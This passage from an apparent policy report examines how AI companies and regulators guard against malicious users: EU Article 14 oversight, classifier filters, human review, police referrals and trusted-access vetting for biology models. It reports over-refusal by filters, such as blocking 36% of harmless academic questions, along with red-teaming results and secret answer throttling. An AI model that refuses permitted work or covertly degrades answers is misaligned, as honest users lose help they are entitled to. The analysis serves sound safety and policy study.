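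Green instead proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval. Applied to AI misuse, this would be closer to access control than to approval of individual actions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

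Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so a person on the loop may be enough. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before an organisation acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

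The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. *Annex III* lists the second, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Annex III does not list biological or chemical research, or weapons development. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the Commission reviewed the list in May 2026 and saw no need for immediate changes.

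None of these oversight duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| The areas listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

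Systems already on the market by the new dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Whether Article 14 covers malicious users depends partly on how one reads "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The article requires oversight to aim to reduce the risks from such misuse as well as from a system's intended use. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, describes this misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Deliberate abuse is often foreseeable, so the wording seems broad enough to include it. But the wording does not mention intent, whereas the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explicitly refer to "intentional misuse", as IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human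 oversight needs* notes.

Even on the broad reading, Article 14 would do little against someone who wanted to cause harm. It leaves much of the oversight to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and does not require the overseer to be independent of that organisation, so a malicious organisation could appoint one of its own members as overseer. Even the two people who verify a biometric match may both work for the deployer. Someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes does not count as a deployer.

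Annex III includes AI systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, so Article 14 will cover some tools for political persuasion. The human oversight it requires could help an honest campaign catch false or offensive messages before they spread, but a covert campaign would be overseeing its own use of the system.

The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, under separate rules that have applied to new models since August 2025. These rules include duties concerning systemic risks, which, as the Act defines them, can involve serious harm to public health or security. The rules are therefore a more natural place than Article 14 to address AI help with developing weapons.

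From 2 December 2026, the July amendment will also prohibit organisations from using AI to create sexual images of children, or intimate images of people without their consent, even if they bypass a system's safeguards to do so. Providers will need reasonable measures to prevent such use wherever it is foreseeable, and the European Union gives content filters and abuse detection as examples. These measures can work against a user who intends the harm because they do not depend on that user's approval.

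## What do AI companies' filters and human reviewers catch?

A company that runs a model can block a request, close an account or call the police without the user's agreement. This makes review by the company a more promising defence against malicious users than approval by the user. But the company's staff mostly see what automated filters flag, and they often have to guess what a stranger intends.

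### The path of a flagged request

A chatbot may refuse to help with a procedure that could make a virus more dangerous, because its developer has trained it to turn down such requests. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI took the test requests from real use and from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The comparison does not measure how many dangerous requests still succeed. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that refusal training changes a model's behaviour without removing its underlying abilities, so companies add safeguards outside the model.

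The main filter is the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes classifiers that check users' requests to Claude Fable 5 for restricted biology tasks and its answers for harmful content. When a classifier detects either, it blocks the request and passes it to a less capable model, which replies instead. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* identifies this model as Claude Opus 4.8, which handles most biology and chemistry requests made to Fable. Anthropic uses similar classifiers for cybersecurity and nuclear weapons.

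A request that looks harmless by itself may look suspicious alongside the user's other requests. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that some risks become clear only over a long conversation or several conversations, so the company's automated systems analyse users' behaviour as well as their words. The Frontier Model Forum thinks such monitoring could identify someone gathering information for a weapon bit by bit, but warns that companies will find it hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading privacy or flagging legitimate research.

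People then review flagged accounts. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant history. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes investigators who also work from public information and tips from intelligence partners, so a case can begin without a flag. They try to establish who is behind an account. They also ban the accounts involved, use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and share it with governments when relevant. Google DeepMind has a team that reviews and investigates suspicious activity across its models, but no public account of its procedure seems to be as detailed as OpenAI's.

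OpenAI can extend a ban to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. The company has also been adding milder responses. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several such conversations.

The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental alternative called throttling, in which the company secretly gives a suspicious user slower or worse answers. A malicious user might waste weeks without realising the company had noticed them. But a scientist flagged by mistake might rely on bad answers without knowing it, which could do more harm than an open refusal.

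### How accurate are the classifiers?

A classifier can block harmless requests or miss dangerous ones. Companies can use ordinary traffic to estimate how often it blocks harmless requests, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of Anthropic's system, reports a test on 5,000 conversations randomly sampled from Claude's free and paying users. The classifiers raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

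Few of those conversations probably concerned advanced biology, so the result is weak evidence of how often a biologist would trigger the filter. A more recent figure has the same problem. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers people asking about every subject, and most of them never ask about a restricted one.

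In a small, informal test published under the name seconds0, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered them all. The false positives varied widely by subject. The classifier blocked every question on high-school biology and 73% of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Anthropic can adjust the classifier at any time, so these rates may change.

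These results are less strange than they look, because Anthropic had chosen to hand over most biology requests. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. A filter set this way restricts a whole subject and does little to identify malicious users. It should stop most weapons questions along with most homework questions, so a high catch rate would not show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

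In its report on Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 update, Anthropic says the new safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. They still trigger more readily than Claude Opus 5's, partly because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's greater cyber capabilities.

No company can calculate what share of dangerous requests it catches, because nobody knows how many go unnoticed in real traffic. To estimate that share, developers have to create harmful requests or ask people to attack the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* used attacks held out of the classifiers' training, including some of unfamiliar kinds. This is a fairer test than reusing training examples, but real attackers may still behave differently.

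*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's system, from an older pair of classifiers that examined requests and answers separately to one built for everyday use. The newest version first applies a linear probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity that takes little compute. A second stage combines the probe with a classifier that reads the request and answer together. This saves money because the more expensive second stage doesn't have to run on everything.

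The researchers measured how many serious weaknesses red-teamers found per thousand queries, which let them compare tests of different lengths. They counted only queries from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, because including people who sent mostly harmless queries would have made the system look stronger than it was. The newest version had the lowest rate of serious weaknesses and used the least computing power. The researchers measured false positives using each system's refusals of real users' requests during its first week in service.

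The rate at which testers find weaknesses helps compare systems, but it does not measure the chance that a dangerous request gets through. One serious weakness could let an attacker ask many questions, and a thousand failed attempts by unskilled testers would show little about a system's safety. Independent testers such as the UK AI Security Institute have found that skilled, persistent attackers can still get past leading models' safeguards, although this has become harder.

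Outsiders have rarely tested the whole process from a worrying conversation to a human response. In one such test, reported by CNA, the non-profit Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT's version for teenagers often alerted parents late or not at all when their children discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Weapons cases go through different procedures, but the finding suggests that even an accurate classifier may not lead to a timely response.

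### Why nearly all flags are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose that in a hypothetical year, users have 10 million conversations about biology with a chatbot, and 100 of them are concerning. If the filter flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest, it raises 95 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

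A large company can easily afford that. The harder problem is keeping reviewers alert, because a reviewer who handles 48 flags a day would see a real one about every other day and dismiss more than a hundred harmless flags for each.

The table shows what would happen if the company improved different parts of the process.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time at ten minutes each |
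|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 1,700 hours |
| Filter catches every concerning conversation | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 1,700 hours |
| Filter makes half as many false positives | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 850 hours |
| Original filter, then a check of account history | 57 | 200 | 22% | 43 hours |

Perfect detection would find five more concerning conversations but would barely change the reviewers' workload. Halving the false positives would halve the workload and double the share of flags worth investigating. OpenAI reports a similar gain in detecting images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), a new classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early testing but found the same number of abusive ones, so each flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse.

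The last row of the table assumes that every conversation comes from a different account and that the company checks each account's history for a second warning sign, such as repeated attempts to get round refusals. Suppose 60% of the concerning accounts show that sign but only 2% of the harmless flagged accounts do. This leaves 57 true flags and 200 false ones. Because the sign is 30 times as common among the concerning accounts, checking for it cuts the number of false flags per true flag by a factor of 30, from about 105 to about 3.5. Reviewers could then spend an hour on each case instead of ten minutes and still finish in about 260 hours.

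With the extra check, reviewers would no longer see 38 concerning accounts that the filter had flagged, unless the company also sampled the flags without the second sign. The check also works only if the second sign is reasonably independent of the first. A virologist whose job triggers one false flag will probably trigger more, so a simple count of earlier flags would single out the busiest legitimate researchers. If 20% of the harmless accounts showed the second sign, 2,000 false flags would pass the check, and fewer than 3% of the flags that passed would be real.

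### What reviewers cannot settle

Human reviewers, like filters, cannot always tell what a user wants, even with more time, because the same information can have both legitimate and harmful uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team does this work at Google DeepMind, describes much of chemistry and biology as "very dual use", The Irish Times reports. Someone misusing biology can keep to technical questions, while someone planning a shooting may name a victim or describe a grievance.

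An account's history may show that the user has asked about vaccines for two years, or that they started last week and went straight to the most dangerous topics. Both patterns are evidence of the user's intent, but a new doctoral student could produce the second one. Most users of a public chatbot have also never named a university or employer that could vouch for them.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the company plans to do. To pass a request to a weaker model, it only has to judge the subject of the request, not the user's character. Banning an account requires evidence that the user broke a rule. Reporting someone to the police because they may be planning an attack requires a judgement about intent, and dual-use conversations provide the least evidence about that. This is a good reason for companies to apply automatic restrictions widely but rarely accuse users.

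Reviewers also lack evidence when a customer uses zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the customer's requests and answers. Businesses have good reasons to want this, such as protecting patients' records or unpublished research. A classifier can still examine each request as it arrives and block it. But if the provider keeps nothing at all, a reviewer who receives a flag cannot read the conversation or compare it with the user's earlier requests. Investigators who learn of a suspect from the police cannot check that person's past conversations either.

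In the invented example, the company could no longer check account history, and fewer than 1% of the flags it had to review would be real. It could reduce the problem by keeping only flagged exchanges, or by keeping a count of flags without the text. It could also refuse to offer zero data retention for its most dangerous capabilities. Each of these options would give the customer less confidentiality than it wanted. A contract with a known laboratory makes up for part of the loss, because the company knows which organisation to call, but the laboratory would have to work out which employee was responsible.

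### When should a company call the police?

The best-documented decision of this kind concerns a shooting rather than biology. On 10 February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, confirmed that an automated system had detected the attacker's account and that human reviewers had then considered both banning it and reporting it to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 but saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a report. After police released the attacker's name, the company discovered that the attacker had used a second account, despite a system meant to recognise banned users. The Canadian police confirmed that OpenAI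 contacted them after the shootings, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*.

The filter and the first human review therefore found a dangerous person, but the ban did not keep that person off ChatGPT, and the reviewers judged the danger too remote to report. That judgement was wrong in hindsight, but it is hard to say how unreasonable it was without knowing how many similar accounts OpenAI had seen whose owners never hurt anyone. It is also unclear what a report would have changed, since police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns, according to Castanet.

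OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for reporting users. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that a conversation can justify a report even if the user never mentions a target, method or time. Under these rules OpenAI would have reported the account. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. The province still sued the company in September 2026 for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

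OpenAI now appears to report far more people to law enforcement than it used to. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure. Mint cites a Wall Street Journal article, based on unnamed sources, that put the usual number at about 15 to 30 a year. If that is right, the new rate is more than 25 times as high. This is not necessarily an improvement, since most of the reports could be false alarms. Judging the policy would require knowing how many reports the police found credible, and how many of the people OpenAI decided not to report later committed violence. The company plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.

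Companies report child sexual abuse material in much larger numbers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. These reports need less guesswork because an abusive image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a violent fantasy or a question about a virus usually isn't.

The requirement of imminent danger is especially unsuitable for biological weapons. Someone trying to make one may need months or years and may not yet have chosen a target or a date, so reviewers who waited for signs of an imminent attack would usually wait too long. OpenAI's more flexible criteria no longer require an explicit plan but still include whether violence may be imminent. A better test for biology would give more weight to the scale of the possible harm and to evidence of practical steps, such as attempts to obtain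 materials. It would also bring more innocent scientists to the attention of the police.

#### The privacy objection

Many people object to companies reporting private conversations at all. After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might do so, Al-Sibai collected the main complaints in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Critics said that armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse, and that a malicious user could pose as someone else and make threats to send the police to that person's home. A public defender worried about criminal lawyers, who often have to write about crimes and owe their clients confidentiality. Others feared that governments would press companies to report more kinds of speech.

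OpenAI partly shares these concerns. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the company avoided reporting too readily because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and raises privacy concerns. The base-rate problem strengthens the objection, because a company that reported every flag in the invented example would send the police about 10,000 innocent people's conversations along with 95 concerning ones.

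OpenAI's reviewers work under confidentiality rules and limits on what they can see, and only a small share of flagged cases reach the deeper investigation that can lead to a report. Therapists also promise confidentiality, but many American states require or allow them to warn someone whom a patient seriously threatens. This comparison supports some exception to confidentiality for AI users, but a reviewer doesn't know the user as a therapist knows a patient, and has only text that may be fiction. Human review also does little against impersonation unless the reviewer can establish who is typing.

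Another reply is that someone other than the company should set the threshold. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister and OpenAI reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic that works on internet policy. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, by Owen and Hayes, argues that Canada should bring consumer chatbots under a new online safety law. Public rules would make decisions more predictable and give people somewhere to complain. They could also increase the government surveillance that critics fear, particularly if officials could read conversations before anyone had found a credible threat. A law that set the criteria and required audits of past decisions would avoid most of that risk.

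Companies' own safety policies are a poor substitute for such rules, even for the catastrophic risks they are meant to address. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' written policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. However, Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them.

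## Who gets access to restricted models, and how are they checked?

Because reviewers often cannot judge a user's purpose from a conversation, companies with trusted access schemes ask for evidence before granting access. A laboratory shows who it is and what it works on, and then receives a model that answers more of its questions. This keeps most strangers away from the most sensitive help, but checking someone's identity and employer reveals little about what they intend to do.

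### OpenAI's schemes for biologists

OpenAI offers biologists several kinds of access, which differ mainly in how freely the model answers. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is an application form and contract for organisations that want to use OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. Applicants must give a verifiable identity and affiliation, show that they have authority to apply, and describe research that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development and supervised teaching.

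The contract also covers insiders. The organisation declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for monitoring insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. Applicants only tick boxes to make these declarations, so the declarations prove little unless OpenAI follows up, which it reserves the right to do.

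OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and planned use. It then lets its models give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, while still blocking answers associated with weapons.

GPT-Rosalind is a separate family of OpenAI models for the life sciences. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it launched in April 2026 with customers such as the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers, Discovery and Research, and added a plan for universities.

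| Scheme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks | Limits that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations with a legitimate biology purpose | Ordinary models for approved biology work | Approved uses only |
| Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use subjects | Blocks on weapons-related answers; monitoring |
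| Rosalind Discovery | Organisations that pass a review | An older Rosalind model for everyday research | Extra safeguards; stricter monitoring than Research |
| Rosalind Research | Organisations that pass a further review | The newest Rosalind model for frontier biology | Internal use only; the model refuses weapons requests |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at American universities | Free access for a limited time | No connection to the laboratory's own software |

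OpenAI checks the government ID of the person who submits a Rosalind application. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, that person must have authority to represent the organisation, and a verified owner or administrator must then accept the terms before anyone can start. The customer decides which of its staff get access and may not share it with outsiders.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls trusted access, under which users are vetted, the model's "primary safeguard". OpenAI trained this version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Unlike with its public flagship models, the company did not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers as the model produced them.

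After granting access, OpenAI still looks for misuse, using classifiers, information from customers and, where available, specialist reviewers. It compares what customers do with the purpose it approved, and can narrow or revoke their access. The approved purpose gives reviewers a point of comparison that they lack with the public chatbot. For example, a laboratory approved for cancer research would need to explain why it had started asking detailed questions about an unrelated virus.

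#### The same model with fewer refusals

OpenAI released the newest version, GPT-Rosalind-6, on 30 October 2026, unusually without any extra training. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main public model. The two models differ in what they will answer and who may use them.

On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and Astra refused 29.2%. With refusals counted as wrong, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did not refuse gives about 86% for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 89% for Astra. These estimates are rough because OpenAI took each model's most common answer over 32 attempts, but they suggest that vetted customers get a model that refuses less often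 rather than one with more knowledge.

The vetting for GPT-Rosalind-6 is therefore only as useful as the safeguards on Astra, the public model. An attacker who got Astra to answer the questions it normally refuses would have most of what laboratories must apply to OpenAI to use. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was different because OpenAI had given it additional training in the life sciences.

GPT-Rosalind-6 also refuses about five times as many of the test questions as its predecessor, which refused 1.8%, so some approved laboratories may find the newer model less helpful on sensitive subjects. OpenAI requires customers to have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions. Because the reviewer works for the customer, this is user-side approval and guards mainly against the model's mistakes.

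### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic divides access mainly by model. The public gets Claude Fable 5 with its broad biology filter, and only selected users get Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic pitched Fable as a safer version of Mythos, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Anthropic originally restricted Mythos because of what the model could do to software, so its choice of early users is weak evidence of how it would vet a biologist.

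Google DeepMind limits downloads of AlphaFold 3 to noncommercial users, so a poorly supervised university laboratory could qualify while a drug company with excellent security would not. The rule protects the company's commercial interests at least as much as it guards against misuse. Carter and Butchello note that companies commonly weigh security and possible misuse alongside business reasons when they decide who gets access to a biological model. EvolutionaryScale, for example, offers its large protein model only as a hosted service but lets academics download a smaller version.

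### What does a capability threshold trigger?

AI companies say in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets two thresholds for biology and chemistry. A model reaches "High" if it could give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human help. Google DeepMind calls its equivalent thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

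OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. It has since given many other models the same rating, including GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra belongs in the Critical category for biology, but he isn't confident of this.

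GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 are both rated High, but OpenAI distributes the first broadly and vets customers for the second. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for any model with this rating, and it can choose between filtering the answers and checking the users, so the rating alone is little guide to who can use a model.

Test scores inform these ratings but do not determine them. OpenAI uses 80% as an indicative threshold on the test of biological risk knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 passes it, with 85.0%, only when refusals are counted as correct answers. OpenAI counts them this way because a refusal may conceal knowledge. With that adjustment, the model passed the High thresholds on three of four tests. Infobae reports that OpenAI says the tests do not fully measure a model's ability to cause biological harm.

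Small choices in how testers run an evaluation can also change a score. OpenAI lowered one of Astra's published biology results from 61.6% to 59.2% after discovering that the testers had given web search to Astra but not to the models they compared it with. A difference this small matters only when a score is near a threshold, which is where companies have to make their decisions.

### One virologist at four risk levels

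In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, published the most detailed public plan for matching checks to risk, a framework by Carter and Butchello. It covers biological design tools rather than chatbots. Each tool gets a risk level from 1 to 4, and higher levels require stricter checks. Checks are also stricter for people who want to download the whole model than for people who use it on the host's computers, where the host can watch for misuse.

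| Risk level | Example of a tool | To use it on the host's computers | To download the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, not validated by experiment | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus common in gene therapy | Identifiable, legitimate users | The same, with a reason to use the tool |
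| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason | The same, with a specific project that needs the tool |

A virologist who works on influenza vaccines at a public university, for example, could download a level 1 tool without identifying herself. To download a level 2 tool, she would register with her university email address, and the host would confirm that the university has a legitimate interest in such tools. This should take her a few minutes, since scientists already do something similar to order many laboratory supplies.

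For a level 3 download, the host has to be more certain of the applicant's identity. It might speak to her on a video call or ask for an identity document. It would then look for publications or conference talks that connect her to the scientific community, and could ask her to complete a course on preventing misuse. The licence would forbid her from sharing the tool.

At level 4, the host also examines the project. It might ask for a researcher's grant documents and evidence that her university supports or oversees the work, then speak to a colleague who knows her plans. If she uses the level 4 tool on the host's computers, she needs only the level 3 checks. The host can then screen her requests and investigate if she makes an unusual number.

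Most tools will probably fall into the lower levels, so a typical biologist would rarely need to show a grant. Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those of some DNA manufacturers, which often ask for a biosafety officer's signed approval for orders that resemble dangerous pathogens. Carter and Butchello think this is reasonable because a design on a computer is not yet a physical substance, and they suggest more oversight where a tool also controls laboratory equipment.

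The framework's main weakness is that few academic developers know enough about both weapons programmes and the tool to assign the risk level properly. Carter and Butchello instead offer some warning signs, such as new experimental data on pathogens and an ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature. They based their guidance on interviews and a workshop with experts, so it reflects informed opinion about which checks are sensible, not measurements of whom those checks would stop.

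### Should universities vouch for their own scientists?

In the NTI framework, the host of a tool investigates the virologist. *Know Your Scientist*, by Jonathan Feldman, Tal Feldman and Annie Anton, proposes leaving most of this work to her university. The paper argues that software cannot reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so a company should instead ask whether it can trust the person designing it.

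In their first tier, the virologist applies through her university, which confirms her identity, role and purpose. The company keeps a list of universities and other institutions whose confirmation it accepts, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. It also refuses anyone on official lists of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations, and anyone with a conviction under biological weapons laws.

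In the second tier, software compares the tool's output with known pathogens and harmful functions. If it flags the virologist's designs because they resemble influenza proteins, a reviewer will see that she declared a vaccine project and let her continue. If a colleague who said he was studying mitochondria produced the same designs, the reviewer would want to know why. The third tier checks for such mismatches over months. People rather than software decide whether to suspend a user.

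Having reviewers compare each flag with the user's declared purpose is a sensible way to use unreliable filters. But someone who wants designs that resemble influenza can falsely declare a vaccine project at the start, and will then look less suspicious than an honest scientist whose interests have changed.

Under Feldman, Feldman and Anton's proposal, a university that repeatedly vouches for people who misuse tools could lose access for all its researchers, and companies would share the names of those they had excluded. The threat should make universities vet more carefully, but it may also discourage them from reporting problems they discover, since hundreds of innocent colleagues could lose their tools. Treating prompt reporting leniently would avoid some of this. Shared lists also need a way to correct mistakes, because a scientist whom one company wrongly excludes could lose access everywhere.

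### The insider problem

The imagined virologist would pass every check described so far even if she meant to misuse the tool, because her job, publications and grant are all real. At the highest NTI level, a colleague confirms her project, but that colleague knows only what she has chosen to share.

The United States has a much older system for vetting people who work with dangerous pathogens. Laboratories that hold certain agents, including the anthrax bacterium, must register with the government, and the FBI checks everyone with access against criminal, immigration and terrorism records. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards.

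The government introduced most of these rules after the anthrax letters of 2001. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for years on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, sent the letters alone. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so the case never went to trial. A National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax in the letters came from, and some of Ivins's former colleagues have disputed his guilt.

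If the FBI was right about Ivins, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history came from someone who would have passed any check of identity, employer or professional purpose. Stricter vetting rules came later, so the case does not show that all vetting is useless. A panel that reviewed Ivins's psychiatric records concluded that they contained enough to disqualify him from a security clearance, had anyone looked into them. Checking such records is far more thorough than asking for a university email address.

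It is also easy to suspect the wrong person. The FBI spent years investigating another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before it turned to Ivins. The government eventually cleared Hatfill and paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. An AI company that tried to judge its customers' characters would have far less evidence than the FBI and would make more of these mistakes. OpenAI leaves the task to the customer, whose insider controls include background checks "where appropriate". Unlike a distant AI company, an employer can notice that someone has become angry or secretive, but a small laboratory may have nobody assigned to watch for such changes.

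Trusted access excludes novices, who would probably struggle in the laboratory anyway, and gives the most help to trained biologists, who are better able to use it. The vetted group should contain far fewer people with bad intentions than the general public does, but any malicious people it does include are more dangerous than the average rejected applicant.

#### What banks have learned

*Know Your Scientist* presents banking as proof that companies can check huge numbers of customers without stopping ordinary business. The evidence that such checks stop crime is much weaker. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money flowing through the financial system, though this figure leaves out the crimes that the checks deter, which nobody can count.

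In an experiment on identity checks, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and asked thousands of firms around the world to set up companies whose owners would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. The firms sold shell companies rather than bank accounts, and most had little reason to care what customers did later. An AI company has more to lose if a customer builds a weapon, but it also earns money by approving customers.

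Researchers could test trusted access schemes in the same way, by submitting applications from invented laboratories. No AI company appears to have published such a test. The companies also don't seem to publish how many applicants they reject, how many customers they later suspend, or how often unapproved people reach a restricted model through a customer's account. Without these figures, outsiders can judge a scheme's rules but not how well its staff apply them.

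### What the checks cost honest researchers

The public models' safeguards already interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI admits that they "can create high friction" for some researchers. Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, an account of a TIME article, reports that James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, finds the refusals frustrating but thinks they are the right decision. Trusted access reduces this friction only for the people who get it, and the rest may fall behind competitors who have a better model.

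Small and poor institutions are the most likely to be left out. Several experts Carter and Butchello interviewed warned that tests of legitimacy favour well-known, well-funded organisations, especially over those in the Global South. A virologist at a new institute may have no institutional email address, few publications and no biosafety committee, which doesn't make her dangerous but gives the reviewer less to check.

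Having to identify themselves can put people off. One of the experts said that some scientists might not want to reveal their research interests because they feared funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought that foreign researchers might hesitate to use a platform run by the American government. Processing applications is also a burden for the host, and a university group that built a useful tool may have nobody to do it once the student who wrote the tool has left.

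In defense of the schemes, Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted tool can reach more people than a free download, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install it. They would let applicants without the usual credentials offer a reasonable explanation instead, and one of their interviewees wanted a person rather than software to judge it. Feldman, Feldman and Anton would let a university sponsor and take responsibility for an independent researcher.

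OpenAI has widened access to GPT-Rosalind in stages. By June 2026, eligible organisations anywhere could apply, and those without a large corporate account could use a workspace that OpenAI manages (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). In October, OpenAI introduced an academic plan and promised sponsored access in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Approved laboratories get up to 30 free seats for up to a year, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026).

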